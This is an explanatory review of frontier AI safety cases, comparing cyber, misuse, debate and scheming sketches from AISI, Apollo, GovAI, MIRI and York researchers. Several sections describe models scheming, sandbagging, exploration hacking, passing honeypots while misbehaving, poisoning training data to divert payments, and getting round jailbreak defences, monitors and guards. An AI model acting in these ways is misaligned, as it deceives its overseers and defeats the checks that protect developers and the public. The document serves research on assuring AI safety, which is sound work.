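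OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that gets through fell from 41% to 8.5%. This is a large improvement, but it isn't the measure that Clymer and colleagues ask for. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried eight times would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors users, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. To find out, OpenAI would need to measure how long a determined person takes to get enough help for a whole attack.

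OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, and has expanded the context its monitoring can use for high-risk users. OpenAI checks that Astra withstands jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing, which shows that the model resists known methods. Outside red teams provide some evidence about new ones.

The premise about copies has the weakest support in the original example. Clymer and colleagues base it on the developer's own commitments and the judgement that no outsider seems likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove the safeguards. That may be reasonable for a model whose main danger is helping novices. But a model that can break into a well-secured network would be valuable to states and criminal groups, so the premise now needs evidence about the developer's security.

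### Training by debate

Cyber and misuse cases mostly concern people who use a model to do harm, but a capable model might also do harm on its own initiative. AISI and Redwood's control sketch argues that monitoring and restrictions would contain a model even if it tried to do harm.

Buhl and colleagues instead argue that training can make a model honest. They focus on work that people can no longer check. In this training, two AI debaters argue over a question, such as whether a research result is correct. A judge decides who won, and training rewards the winner. In practice, the judge would be another model that imitates human judgement. The debaters focus on one disputed point at a time until the question is simple enough to judge. This is meant to make false answers lose, because an equally capable opponent can expose them.

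The system in the sketch is slightly better than humans at AI research. One copy works for about 12 hours in an offline data centre, does what would take people one or two weeks, and sends out something like a research paper. The developer then resets the data centre. Another copy advises staff but can't run code, and would need a similar safety case of its own. The argument for the research agent has four main claims:

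1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible. Neither debater could do much better by changing strategy, a state that game theorists call an equilibrium.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small, known fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a set limit during use, because debate and retraining continue.
4. An agent with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

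Nobody can check the answers directly, so the developer has to argue for the second claim indirectly. Buhl and colleagues imagine a process, which would take far too many resources to run, where a judge assesses every possible argument and counterargument. The developer would prove that debate reaches almost the same answers as this process, then argue that the process is reliable.

The fourth claim depends on the stakes being low. If one decision can do at most ρ of damage, and the developer retrains the model every *k* decisions, then ρ*k* must be small compared with everything at stake. With a perfect training signal, the total loss over *T* decisions (here a number of decisions, not the harm threshold) grows roughly as ρ*k*√*T*, so the average loss per decision shrinks over time. An imperfect signal adds a loss of about ρε′*T*, where ε′ is the error rate left after training, and the average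 of this added loss doesn't shrink with more decisions.

An average error rate can also hide a cluster of errors. Suppose, in another invented example, that each run has 1,000 actions, 0.1% of actions are bad, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. If the errors were independent, the chance of ten or more in one run would be about one in nine million. But the same rate allows 100 bad actions over 100 runs, and a scheming model could save them all for a single run. Retraining would discourage this only where the judge can recognise the errors. Buhl and colleagues do list coordination between runs as a defeater, since the agent might interfere with the reset, or separate copies might arrive at the same plan without communicating.

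### The problems AISI offers to researchers

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". They group the missing work into five areas: better debate protocols, experiments, exploration hacking, high-stakes uses, and the link between honesty and alignment.

| Problem | What could go wrong | Research they propose |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated arguments | A debater wins with an argument whose flaw neither side can find in a reasonable time | Prove that a new protocol avoids this |
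| Efficiency | Good play exists in theory, but ordinary training can't find it | Prove tighter limits on the computing needed |
| Stability | Small changes in estimated probabilities change the final answer | Remove the need for stability, or measure how often it fails |
| Shifting definitions | A term changes meaning between parts of an argument, and a judge who sees one part doesn't notice | Combine protocols that punish inconsistency |
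| Human error | Judges share biases that debaters can exploit | Measure the errors and improve the tools and procedures |
| Exploration hacking | A model avoids trying a winning strategy so that training won't reinforce it | Build models that do this on purpose and test ways to detect it |
| High-stakes use | One mistake does serious damage before retraining can correct it | Find guarantees for rare and unfamiliar cases |
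| Honesty and alignment | A model gives true answers but still acts against its developer's aims | Study how far honest answers lead to safe actions |

In the new protocol, prover-estimator debate, one debater breaks an argument into smaller claims and the other assigns each a probability. This is meant to make obfuscation a losing strategy. The protocol gives no answer when stability fails, which is safe but would make the model useless if stability failed often.

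Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking a major gap and expect a solution to need new methods that examine the model's internals. They also suggest some behavioural checks, such as freezing one debater and continuing to train its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward doesn't fall much, the opponent probably had no strong strategy left to discover. Buhl and colleagues present this test as a check on the frozen debater, but the result is evidence about the opponent. The explanation would need more detail before anyone relied on it.

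There is little experimental evidence on whether debate would work with a superhuman researcher, which is the situation that matters most. Debate has helped judges when the debaters could see information that the judges could not, but so far this benefit has not appeared in experiments where the debaters had little or no such advantage. A superhuman researcher's advantage would be partly in reasoning, so success at revealing a hidden passage of text is weak evidence that debate would work in that case. Most experiments also used a single set of reading questions and short debates.

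Even a complete solution would cover only low-stakes settings. In high-stakes settings the third and fourth claims both fail, because a single error may be enough to cause disaster. Buhl and colleagues still see a use for the low-stakes case, because an early research system that could safely work on alignment might help solve it for its successors.

### What the three sketches assume or exclude

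All three sketches depend on the developer's conduct, on somebody's decision about acceptable risk, and on a choice of which harms to count.

| Question | Cyber template | Misuse example | Debate sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the developer act honestly and keep its promises? | Suggests outside checks on the choice of tasks; leaves the incentive against withdrawing a model unanswered | Mostly assumes that the developer follows its own procedures | Suggests a commitment to regular outside verification |
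| How much risk is acceptable? | Openly out of scope | The developer sets T | Does not define an unacceptable outcome precisely |
| Which harms count? | Cyberattacks | Large-scale harm by novices through one route | Sabotage of AI research, mainly through false papers |

The assumption about conduct is most serious in the misuse example, where the evidence that the developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month is the developer's own policy of doing so. If the red team's results would force a company to restrict its best-selling model, managers might delay, and the case would then fail even if the measurements were excellent. An outside body with access to the results could reduce that risk, but Clymer and colleagues do not include one in their argument.

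Goemans and colleagues reasonably leave out a numerical limit on risk, because they think a number would suggest more precision than the science can yet support and that the right level depends on benefits and values as well as tests. But the invented misuse example passes with a threshold of $300 million and fails with one of $250 million, so whoever sets the threshold can decide the result. Goemans and colleagues also point out that several risks, each acceptable alone, might be unacceptable together. They suggest that developers use assessments by third parties, including government authorities, to settle this.

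The cyber template allows for separate safety cases about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and about loss of control. Its introduction also mentions political manipulation, deepfake pornography, surveillance and social bias as harms that AI already causes or could make worse. None of the three sketches contains an argument about any of these, though Goemans and colleagues describe their list of risk areas as incomplete. A developer could complete all three sketches without checking whether its model treats job applicants fairly or helps people make sexual images of others without their consent.

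## Which gaps do nonprofits and academic alignment researchers name?

Nonprofit and university researchers name many of the same scientific gaps as AISI, and add two that AISI mostly leaves to others in its sketches: who would review a safety case, and how confident a reviewer could be in its conclusion. Most of these researchers expect further work to narrow the gaps. But three writers published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, argue that some gaps will stay open regardless of what research developers do in the near future.

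### Rating the arguments

Clymer and colleagues made the earliest explicit judgement of which arguments research could support. They describe sixteen arguments and rate each as weak, moderate or strong on three scales:

- **Practicality.** An argument is strong if a frontier company could do the remaining work within a year, and moderate if it needs advances in a field that is already making steady progress. It is weak if it needs a breakthrough of a kind that field has not yet seen.
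- **Maximum strength.** A strong argument could bring the risk of catastrophe down to an acceptable level by itself. A moderate one needs help from others of similar strength, and a weak one only adds support.
- **Scalability.** This is how capable AI can become before the argument fails. A moderate argument still works for AI that can do half the cognitive work, by economic value, in one of the world's ten largest economies. A strong one works even when people can't reliably check what the AI produces.

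No argument gets top marks on all three. The table gives seven examples, following the explanations where these differ from the summary labels.

| Argument | Practicality | Strength | Scalability | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model fails tests of dangerous abilities | Moderate to strong | Strong | Weak | Very useful models will have some of these abilities |
| The model can't plan deception without writing it down | Strong | Strong | Weak to moderate | Better models may need to write less |
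| Researchers can see that the model is not planning deception | Weak to moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Current methods may miss fine detail |
| Similar training has produced well-behaved models | Strong | Moderate | Moderate | The new model may differ from those studied |
| Developers can predict the behaviour of specially built test models | Strong | Moderate | Strong | The test models may be poor analogies |
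| A mathematical proof shows that the model is safe | Weak | Strong | Strong | Nobody knows what to prove |
| The model has more to gain from behaving well | Strong | Weak | Moderate | Its preferences may be hard to satisfy |

Tests of dangerous abilities are practical because developers already run them. They can also give strong evidence of safety if the model is far from dangerous, as GPT-2 was. But a model that can do half of all cognitive work could probably also do something dangerous, such as earn enough money online to keep copies of itself running. AISI's tests have since ruled out arguing that OpenAI's two Astra models are safe because they lack the ability to carry out cyberattacks.

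A mathematical proof would hold however capable the model became, but existing proof methods work for neural networks only in simple settings. Clymer and colleagues also knew of no mathematical property that would establish trustworthy behaviour in the real world, so researchers would have to find one before they could try to prove that a model has it.

Arguments based on specially built test models, which the paper calls testbeds, are among its best-rated. In one version, an evaluator trains two models, one of which misbehaves on a narrow set of inputs. The developer must identify that model using only inputs on which both behave well. Success would show that the developer's methods can find hidden misbehaviour, at least of the kind the evaluator planted.

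The incentive arguments depend on a premise that is hard to establish. Suppose a developer trains a model to pursue only its next reward, a number between 0 and 1. The model gets at least 0.9 for behaving acceptably and 0 if the developer catches it attempting something catastrophic. If *p* is the chance of getting caught, the average reward for an attempt is at most 1 − *p*, which is less than the reward for behaving acceptably once *p* exceeds 10%. That is much easier to achieve than catching every attempt. However, the developer must first show that the model really pursues only this reward, which is about as hard as showing that it is trustworthy.

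People don't always respond to incentives as their employers want. Clymer and colleagues surveyed thirty people, and 17% said they would not report a misaligned AI that threatened to make them suffer later. The sample is tiny, but the result is a reason not to assume that human reviewers are incorruptible.

The ratings are informal, and the reasons given for them are more useful than the exact grades. Joshua Clymer developed most of the paper's content, so the ratings are close to one researcher's judgement. Some of the labels also conflict with the text. For example, the argument that a model is safe because it is isolated is labelled weak on scalability, but the explanation describes its scalability as moderate.

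### What a case against scheming would need

Balesni and colleagues, led by Apollo Research, concentrate on scheming and ask what tests could establish about it. They split the risk into three factors:

*P*(scheming causes an unacceptable outcome) = *P*(the model can scheme) × *P*(it will scheme, if it can) × *P*(an unacceptable outcome follows, if it schemes)

The product is small if any one factor is small enough, so a developer can choose which factor to focus on. The formula mainly helps organise the reasoning. In 2024 the team thought that any actual probabilities would very likely be miscalibrated.

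Four of their five arguments are as follows.

| Argument | Factor | What researchers would test | What they must assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming inability | Can it scheme? | Whether the model can recognise that its overseers have different goals, then play along, evade them or try to change those goals | A model that can't reason this way won't cause this kind of harm |
| Harm inability | Would harm follow? | Sabotage, hacking, self-replication and persuasion of powerful people | The tests cover every ability that matters |
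| Alignment via evaluation | Will it scheme? | Behaviour in "honeypots", which are staged opportunities to misbehave | The honeypots are varied enough, and researchers would notice a model that was only pretending to behave |
| Alignment via training | Will it scheme? | Which features of training produce signs of scheming | Researchers have checked most of the likely features, and the results carry over to the real model |

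Both inability arguments also need four general premises: the developer's list of dangerous abilities is complete, the tests cover the whole list, the tasks are realistic enough to predict behaviour in use, and the evaluators draw out nearly everything the model can do. Balesni and colleagues propose work on all four, including automated test-writing, research on whether weakness at one task predicts weakness at another, and outside scrutiny of the tasks. It is unclear when work on the first premise would be finished, because there is no agreed procedure for showing that a list of dangers is complete.

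The premise about drawing out a model's abilities gets the closest attention. Fine-tuning on good solutions is the main proposed remedy for sandbagging, and it depends on three further assumptions:

1. The model can't resist the training or notice when a test differs from it.
2. The examples are at least as good as the model's own best work. They won't be if they come from a model that is already sandbagging.
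3. The examples show the approach that suits this particular model. If a model solves physics problems best by running simulations, training it on algebraic solutions could make it look weaker than it is.

A developer could instead monitor the model for signs of sandbagging. This is feasible as long as the model has to reason in plain language. It becomes harder if the model can disguise its written reasoning, and as of 2024 it was impossible if the model could scheme without writing anything down.

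The scheming inability argument has its own weakness, because a model that can't scheme could still carry out someone else's harmful plan. Researchers have trained a model to insert security flaws into code under certain conditions, and a malicious employee could do the same. The developer must therefore also show that nobody has tampered with the training data, that the model would be harmless even after tampering, or that safeguards would catch it.

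The alignment arguments have only a supporting role. Balesni and colleagues say there is little agreement on how to make them strong, or on whether that is possible. A model might behave well in a honeypot because it detects the test, because the opportunity isn't worth the risk, or because it misbehaves only occasionally. A model that misbehaves at a rate of one in 10,000 would have about a 90% chance of passing all of 1,000 honeypots. Over a million real opportunities, a figure chosen here for illustration, it would misbehave about 100 times.

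They then apply the arguments to an imaginary AI agent that prepares training data inside an AI company. The agent could poison that data, for instance by altering examples of invoices so that a customer's model later sends payments to a digital wallet the agent controls. The scheming inability argument fails because the agent shows strong visible scheming ability and its reasoning won't always be monitored. The harm inability argument fails too, because the agent succeeds about half the time when the developer tells it to attempt the wallet attack in a simulation. The developer therefore has to rely mainly on the fifth argument, control.

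The honeypot evidence in this example is weaker than it looks. The agent acts safely and honestly in 99.9% of 1,000 honeypots, which means it misbehaves in one. Balesni and colleagues count this result in the agent's favour without explaining the failure, and their final argument puts the misbehaviour rate at "at most 0.1%". But one failure in 1,000 is consistent with a true rate of almost 0.5%. The failure might be harmless, but a reviewer of a safety case about scheming should ask about it first.

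### Who would review a safety case?

Buhl and colleagues at GovAI separate technical gaps from institutional ones because even a sound argument is of little use if nobody can check it.

The first of the two main technical gaps they name is the lack of an agreed method. Many standard risk assessment techniques are hard to apply to frontier models because the models have a very wide range of uses and nobody fully understands how they work. Experts already disagreed in 2024 about how much assurance the existing tests provided, and GovAI expected the disagreement to grow. Lee and colleagues have since published templates for some difficult cases, such as judging how much risk a system adds when there is no ground truth to compare it with. Templates can make the reasoning more consistent, but developers still have to find the evidence.

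The second technical gap is the lack of reliable safeguards for much more capable models. Developing them may require scientific breakthroughs. Regulators also have to decide how good a safety case must be. GovAI's illustrative standard treats a risk as unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people is at least one in 10 million per year.

The institutional gaps concern the people and organisations around the case:

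- **Review process.** A developer should give different teams the jobs of writing, reviewing and attacking the case. A regulator needs a body that can store confidential material securely, with an appeals process or regular audits to keep that body in check.
- **Capacity.** Independent reviewers, such as an ethics board, may have little time or practical experience with frontier models. An internal safety team knows more but is less independent. Governments may have to pay unusually high salaries to hire people with the right expertise.
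- **Third parties.** Outside organisations could supply evidence, repeat selected tests or review the whole case. They could also write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, an idea from Clymer and colleagues, who compare the process to putting the AI on trial.
- **Accountability.** GovAI lists accountability mechanisms as a subject for policy research but says little about what they should be.

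Closing most of these gaps takes money, legal powers and companies' willingness to give outsiders access, which laboratory research can't provide. METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report within a year or so of GovAI's paper, which shows that outside review of a whole case is possible. But Anthropic arranged that review voluntarily, and the reviewers in OpenAI's training guidelines all work for OpenAI. No regulator yet has the role GovAI describes.

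Buhl and colleagues think developers should start writing safety cases before all this is in place, because they will learn the method mainly by writing them. They expect early cases to be experimental and warn decision-makers not to rely on them yet. They are stricter about safeguards for very dangerous models, and think a developer shouldn't deploy such a model until it can show that the model is safe enough.

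### Putting a number on confidence

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, by Steve Barrett and five others at Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, describes an attempt to estimate how likely the argument in a safety case based on AISI's cyber template is to be wrong. That question can remain even after a reviewer accepts every step of the argument.

The team separates the risk stated in a claim from confidence in the claim. Suppose a weather forecaster predicts sun tomorrow, and such forecasts have been right 19 times out of 20. That record supports 95% confidence in the forecast. A safety case needs a similar figure, but there is no long record of past forecasts to calculate it from.

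The researchers first make the argument logically complete and look for reasons to doubt it. In one invented fragment, a developer says it could detect a new type of cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. No earlier novel attack has caused more than $1 billion of damage in the seven days after its detection, so the developer concludes that an attack using AI won't either. This follows only if AI-enabled attacks cause damage no faster than earlier ones. The seven-day limit also depends on staff following the emergency plan, which they may not do under pressure.

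Next, each lowest-level claim needs a probability. The team adapts the Delphi method, in which experts usually make separate estimates, read one another's reasoning and revise. The team replaces the experts with language models. This makes the process easier to repeat and perhaps more transparent, but the estimates can still be wrong, particularly for attacks that have never happened.

Finally, the researchers combine the probabilities. They try two methods on a fragment with seven components and find that each component needs 99.3% confidence for the overall claim to reach 95%. One method multiplies the probabilities, and 0.993⁷ is about 0.952. The other adds the doubts, and seven doubts of 0.7% total 4.9%. A full case has many more components. With fifty at 99.3% each, overall confidence falls to about 70% by the first method and 65% by the second.

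Even 95% confidence in a safety case would not be enough for GovAI's illustrative risk limit of one in 10 million, because doubts about the argument can easily matter more than the small risk it is meant to establish. Suppose a reviewer is 95% sure that a model meets this limit, and that if the case is wrong, the true risk is one in 1,000 a year (an invented figure). The 5% doubt then contributes a risk of one in 20,000 a year, which is 500 times the limit.

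*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* gives several reasons why the final number is hard to trust:

- Many of the lowest-level claims concern future events, so there is little basis for confidence above 99%.
- Frontier AI has no equivalent of the standards for cars and aircraft software, which set how much assurance a given level of risk requires.
- In an earlier study of 19 safety case practitioners, 13 had a negative view of numerical methods and only one had a positive view.
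- Bloomfield and Rushby, whose Assurance 2.0 method the team used, say that its absolute values mean little. They recommend using them to compare arguments or decide where more work would help most.

The attempt still improved the case, because the researchers had to write down hidden assumptions and decide which doubts mattered most. The result might look better if several arguments supported the same claim, though less so where they overlap, as Bowman found with Anthropic's pilot.

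### Can near-term research close these gaps?

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that developers claim to understand risks that nobody understands. They speak for themselves, not for all of MIRI. They mainly criticize the safety policies that five developers had published by March 2025, some of which have since changed. But many safety case sketches depend on the same tests and lists of threats as those policies.

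They start from the premise, which most test designers accept, that a test shows the least a model can do, not the most. They also see no good way to know that a set of tests covers every danger. Google DeepMind, for example, planned to identify the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm, but there may be several unrelated routes to the same harm. A model might help create a dangerous pathogen through deep knowledge of biology, a general ability to learn new skills, or skill at planning and delegating the work.

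Researchers could add all three to the list. Collman and colleagues reply that a much more capable model may find a route nobody has thought of, and that experiments on today's models mostly improve our understanding of the past. On this view, the premise that developers have considered every important danger may stay unsupported however much near-term research they do. Collman and colleagues want policies that allow for that possibility from the start.

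Collman and colleagues also want developers to publish a numerical estimate of the total risk, including unknown dangers, along with the level of risk they are willing to accept. Anthropic's policy left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because the company did not yet understand it well enough. Collman and colleagues would accept this omission if Anthropic could support a claim that the risk was below a stated figure, but they don't consider a lack of understanding enough to justify it.

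The MIRI writers and the Arcadia Impact team want numbers for different purposes, so this conflicts less with the Arcadia team's experience than it seems to. The Arcadia researchers tried to calculate a confidence level that could support a decision to deploy, and found that very hard. The MIRI writers would accept a guess, because publishing one shows outsiders what the developer believes and gives them something to challenge. Even a very uncertain estimate could do that, though it could not show that a model is safe.

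The sketch writers already accept much of the MIRI argument. Clymer and colleagues say that red teams "will inevitably miss threat vectors", and suggest that developers leave a margin of safety by stopping well short of dangerous abilities. A margin helps if abilities improve gradually between tests. Balesni and colleagues list gradual improvement as an assumption and note that some abilities seem to appear suddenly. The MIRI writers find that assumption much less plausible, and point out that nobody knows how often a developer would have to test to catch every important jump. Records from earlier models can show how common jumps have been, but they can't rule out a larger one in the next model.

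The sketch writers have other reasons to continue. Clymer and colleagues want companies and regulators to prepare before they face the hardest decisions, and hope a detailed argument will give researchers who disagree something specific to discuss. Balesni and colleagues want to start a debate about how much evidence each assumption needs. None of them claims to have shown that an advanced model is safe, so the charge of unreasonable confidence applies more to the developers' policies than to the sketches.

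The two sides differ more over what happens if a premise can't be supported. Under GovAI's approach, the safety case would fail and the developer should not deploy the model. Collman and colleagues think a decision not to deploy could come too late, because training a sufficiently capable model may itself be catastrophic. They also doubt that developers will stop when they should, and point out that Anthropic had removed from its policy a promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

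## Which gaps do university safety engineers say the others miss?

The MIRI writers fear that a decision about deployment may come too late, because training alone could be catastrophic. Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan at the University of York also think most sketch writers start too late, because engineers in aviation or nuclear power make a system safe mainly through design choices, which the safety case records. In their March 2026 paper, Feakins and colleagues also say that sketch writers skip the systematic search for hazards, focus on catastrophes at the expense of other harms, and misuse the notation.

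Sketch writers recommend safety cases because other dangerous industries use them. If the writers leave out the techniques those industries rely on, that reason no longer holds, and Feakins and colleagues think the result should be called something else. Strictly, this argument works only if the writers have borrowed nothing useful, and the York authors acknowledge that every paper they surveyed draws on safety engineering in some form. The dispute is therefore about how much is missing.

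### Starting at release

The main example is the 2024 paper by Clymer and colleagues, which focuses on deployment decisions for a limited "deployment window", though they say developers could adapt the method to decisions about training. Feakins and colleagues compare this approach with aircraft safety. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers reduced the chance of harm at every stage of development, and bird-strike testing is only one of many checks. A developer that trains a model, tests it and finds nothing wrong has done only the last part of this work.

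The earlier work might include changing the pretraining data so the model learns less about weapons. Managers might also consider the risks of a new architecture, such as one that performs better but reasons in a form people can't read, before anyone builds it. After release, the work continues until the developer retires the model.

Buhl and colleagues, who are among the sketch writers, noted in 2024 that companies in some fields work this way. The York authors credit them for this but want much more detail. They also object to a suggestion by AISI's Hilton and colleagues that developers could write a separate safety case for pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. They read the same paper as implying that arguments about an organisation's culture and training matter only for less capable systems. They think the reverse is more plausible, since people who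 can't see inside a powerful model depend more on the organisation around it.

The York researchers' choice of documents makes the gap look somewhat wider than it is. Their list of thirteen, which they call illustrative, omits Google DeepMind's scheming case and Anthropic's pilot report. Both concern real models, while most of the sketches on the list concern hypothetical models, which have no development history to record. Anthropic changed its training after the pilot, which is the kind of link between safety case and development that the York researchers ask for.

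OpenAI's training guidelines came out six months after the York paper and address more of its objection, because they apply while the model is still changing. OpenAI's later account of how it manages risk extends the coverage to internal use and release. However, the guidelines start at reinforcement learning, after the developer has chosen the pretraining data. The coverage is also split between documents, so York's objection to separate cases for separate stages still applies.

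### Finding the hazards

In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. Engineers describe the system and its setting, then search methodically for what could go wrong. In one method, HAZOP, they consider what would happen if each output of the system were late, wrong or absent. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) suggest that for AI, engineers should also consider what would happen if an output were a lie, biased or offensive.

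Sketch writers tend to start from a danger they already have in mind, such as scheming or help with weapons. Outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case, for example, found almost no threat modelling behind its premise about human oversight. Wider evidence also supports York's complaint. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, and that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature.

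In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby say that no modern aircraft has crashed because someone failed to check that a system met its specification. Investigators traced the failures to safety requirements that did not deal with all the hazards. In the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, the designers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. If AI follows this pattern, better tests for known dangers would miss the worst problems. But AI testing is much less mature than aircraft testing, so developers may have to worry about both overlooked hazards and systems that don't meet their specifications.

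### Harm below the level of catastrophe

Clymer and colleagues set the threshold for catastrophe at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether, under this definition, a model's having learned the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches billions. They also cite sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which could amplify bias or cause psychological harm without causing a catastrophe.

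Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks may become intolerable when a system repeats them on a vast scale. Suppose a model has 500 million users and its bad advice costs 1% of them $400 each (invented figures). The total is $2 billion, but no single incident would look like a catastrophe.

A year before the York critique, Habli and six co-authors had proposed a broader kind of safety case. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, call their approach balanced, integrated and grounded:

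- **Balanced** means that the case considers safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and equity, and deals openly with conflicts between them.
- **Integrated** means that it joins the technical argument to the social and ethical ones, so that a reader can trace who is responsible for what.
- **Grounded** means that it keeps established habits of safety engineering, such as attention to context and effort in proportion to risk.

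The approach applies to narrow tools as well as frontier models. It would cover unfair treatment and loss of privacy, which AISI's three sketches leave out. But a broad case takes more work, which may leave less time for the hardest questions about dangerous models. A case limited to catastrophes is reasonable if it states that limit and nobody presents it as proof that the model is safe in general.

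### Notation and disputed methods

Feakins and colleagues cite the cyber template as an example of misused notation. One of its claims is that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. They say the diagram connects this claim directly to evidence, without an argument explaining why the evidence is enough. Goemans and colleagues discuss novel attacks in their text, but a reviewer who works from the diagram could miss that reasoning. The claim's wording is also a problem, because no evidence could show that the risk of an unknown kind of attack is zero.

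Safety engineers don't agree on every method, so some of York's corrections reflect one side of a debate. Feakins and colleagues object to Clymer's proposal for "risk cases", partly because the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. But Bloomfield and Rushby recommend very similar "counter-cases", which Bloomfield and his fellow reviewers used on Google DeepMind's case. The York team also points out that engineers have usually kept safety cases and security cases separate, while Bloomfield and Rushby want to combine them. Combining them makes more sense for models that might help attackers or that attackers might obtain.

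### What York would do instead

Feakins and colleagues want risk management to come first and the safety case to explain its results. Otherwise a case can become "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision someone has already made. The term comes from the official review of the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006.

The basic tool is a hazard log, a running record of each hazard and the actions meant to deal with it. AI developers already publish much of the information needed for one in test results, blog posts and system cards. A log would bring it together and show which hazards nobody is working on.

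Derived safety requirements then specify what a developer must achieve for each hazard. Suppose a company expects 10,000 serious requests a year for help with a chemical weapon, and a regulator allows no more than ten to succeed. The company's filters must stop at least 99.9% of them. These numbers are invented, and frontier AI has no regulator or industry standard that sets real ones. The York authors call this gap one of the most significant challenges for AI safety cases. They suggest that the capability levels in developers' safety policies could become something like the safety integrity levels used in other industries, which set how much a safeguard must reduce a risk.

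Residual risk is what remains after the developer has done this work. York illustrates it with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons:

1. The model learns about these weapons from its pretraining data, and the developer can't remove every relevant passage.
2. Training with human feedback teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests, but does so imperfectly.
3. Deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before answering, reduces the remaining risk further.
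4. A named "risk owner" decides whether to accept what is left.

York's risk owner accepts the residual risk of increased sycophancy, a side effect of the training with human feedback. This is a good example of a safeguard creating a new hazard, but it leaves out the figure a risk owner would need most, which is how much risk of help with weapons remains after the third step.

British safety law requires companies to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing a risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000. The expected saving is $500,000 a year, a hundredth of the cost, so the company could probably justify omitting the safeguard.

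Feakins and colleagues say that the severity of existential risk seems infinite, so even a tiny probability of it would rule out deployment, and that ALARP eases this problem. ALARP can't solve it alone, because if the harm is infinite, any reduction in its probability is worth any cost, and no safeguard is ever disproportionate. Somebody must first decide how much existential risk is tolerable, and ALARP can then guide efforts to reduce it further. Goemans and colleagues also left the decision about how much risk is acceptable out of the cyber template.

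### York's own argument

Feakins and colleagues illustrate their approach with an argument in goal structuring notation, which by 2014 was used in the safety cases of about three-quarters of British military aircraft. The top goal is that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". Below it are two hazardous events. One is CBRN capabilities, and the other is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. The argument then covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

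This layout answers the whole-life objection but repeats two of the faults York finds in others. Its top goal concerns only catastrophe, and its diagram starts from two familiar dangers without a search for more. The authors say they chose two of many possible hazards, but they don't show how a systematic search would have led to these two.

The York team cites twelve works as evidence and adds no new results. One of the twelve is AISI's debate sketch, which its authors consider weak with current techniques. Citing it can show that researchers have thought about the problem, but not that anyone has controlled the hazard.

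OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that deliberative alignment reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%, which Feakins and colleagues treat as an implicit argument about risk reduction. But these rates were measured in tests, and a deceptive model might recognise that it is being tested. York's argument includes no new way to rule this out.

The hardest premise is that good behaviour in tests is not a pretence, and York's argument supports it no better than the sketches it draws on. The York team plans further work on standards and reusable argument patterns but proposes no research on detecting deception, so the premise remains an assumption in their safety case. The debate sketch at least includes some experiments for researchers to run.

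### Why testing can't provide high confidence

Bloomfield and Rushby use a calculation to explain why safety engineers distrust a case based on tests alone. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing and nobody knows anything else about it, its chance of running another *n* hours without failing is only about 50%. One way to get this figure is to assume at the start that every failure rate is equally likely. After *n* successful trials, the chance of *n* more is then (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), which approaches one half as *n* grows.

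Commercial aircraft must have less than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Engineers would have to run a system for about 115,000 years, or a thousand copies for more than a century, to support that by testing alone. They avoid this by examining the design. If they are 95% confident that it contains no faults, *n* hours without failure can support a prediction of roughly 10*n* more. A small fleet might need 100,000 safe hours in its first year, so 10,000 hours of tests would be enough, which ten copies could complete in six weeks.

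Engineers can't examine the design of a large AI model in this way because nobody understands well enough how the model works internally. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that black-box methods such as random testing and red-teaming "deliver very low confidence". They speculate that existential risks might require a failure rate as low as one in a trillion.

The engineers prefer to trust the AI less and surround it with simpler systems, called guards, that check its actions and block dangerous ones. If an AI writes a schedule, for example, ordinary software can check it without anyone knowing how the AI produced it. For open-ended work, the guard may itself need AI, which weakens the guarantee. Alignment researchers have not missed this idea, since it is close to the control arguments that AISI and Redwood had already developed.

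In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby go further and call the alignment of opaque models intractable. They also describe threats from artificial general intelligence as remote, because they think the technology is a long way from real intelligence. That judgement already looks out of date, since fourteen months later AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest test network without human help. The case for safeguards outside the model doesn't depend on the forecast, but those safeguards are also software, and a model with these skills might find a way around them.

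### Does the decision-maker understand the case?

A safety case can also fail because the person who approves it doesn't understand it. Barrett and colleagues argue in their August 2026 paper that a good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system. They say this evidence is weaker now that companies work under more time pressure and AI can produce a coherent document that no human has fully thought through.

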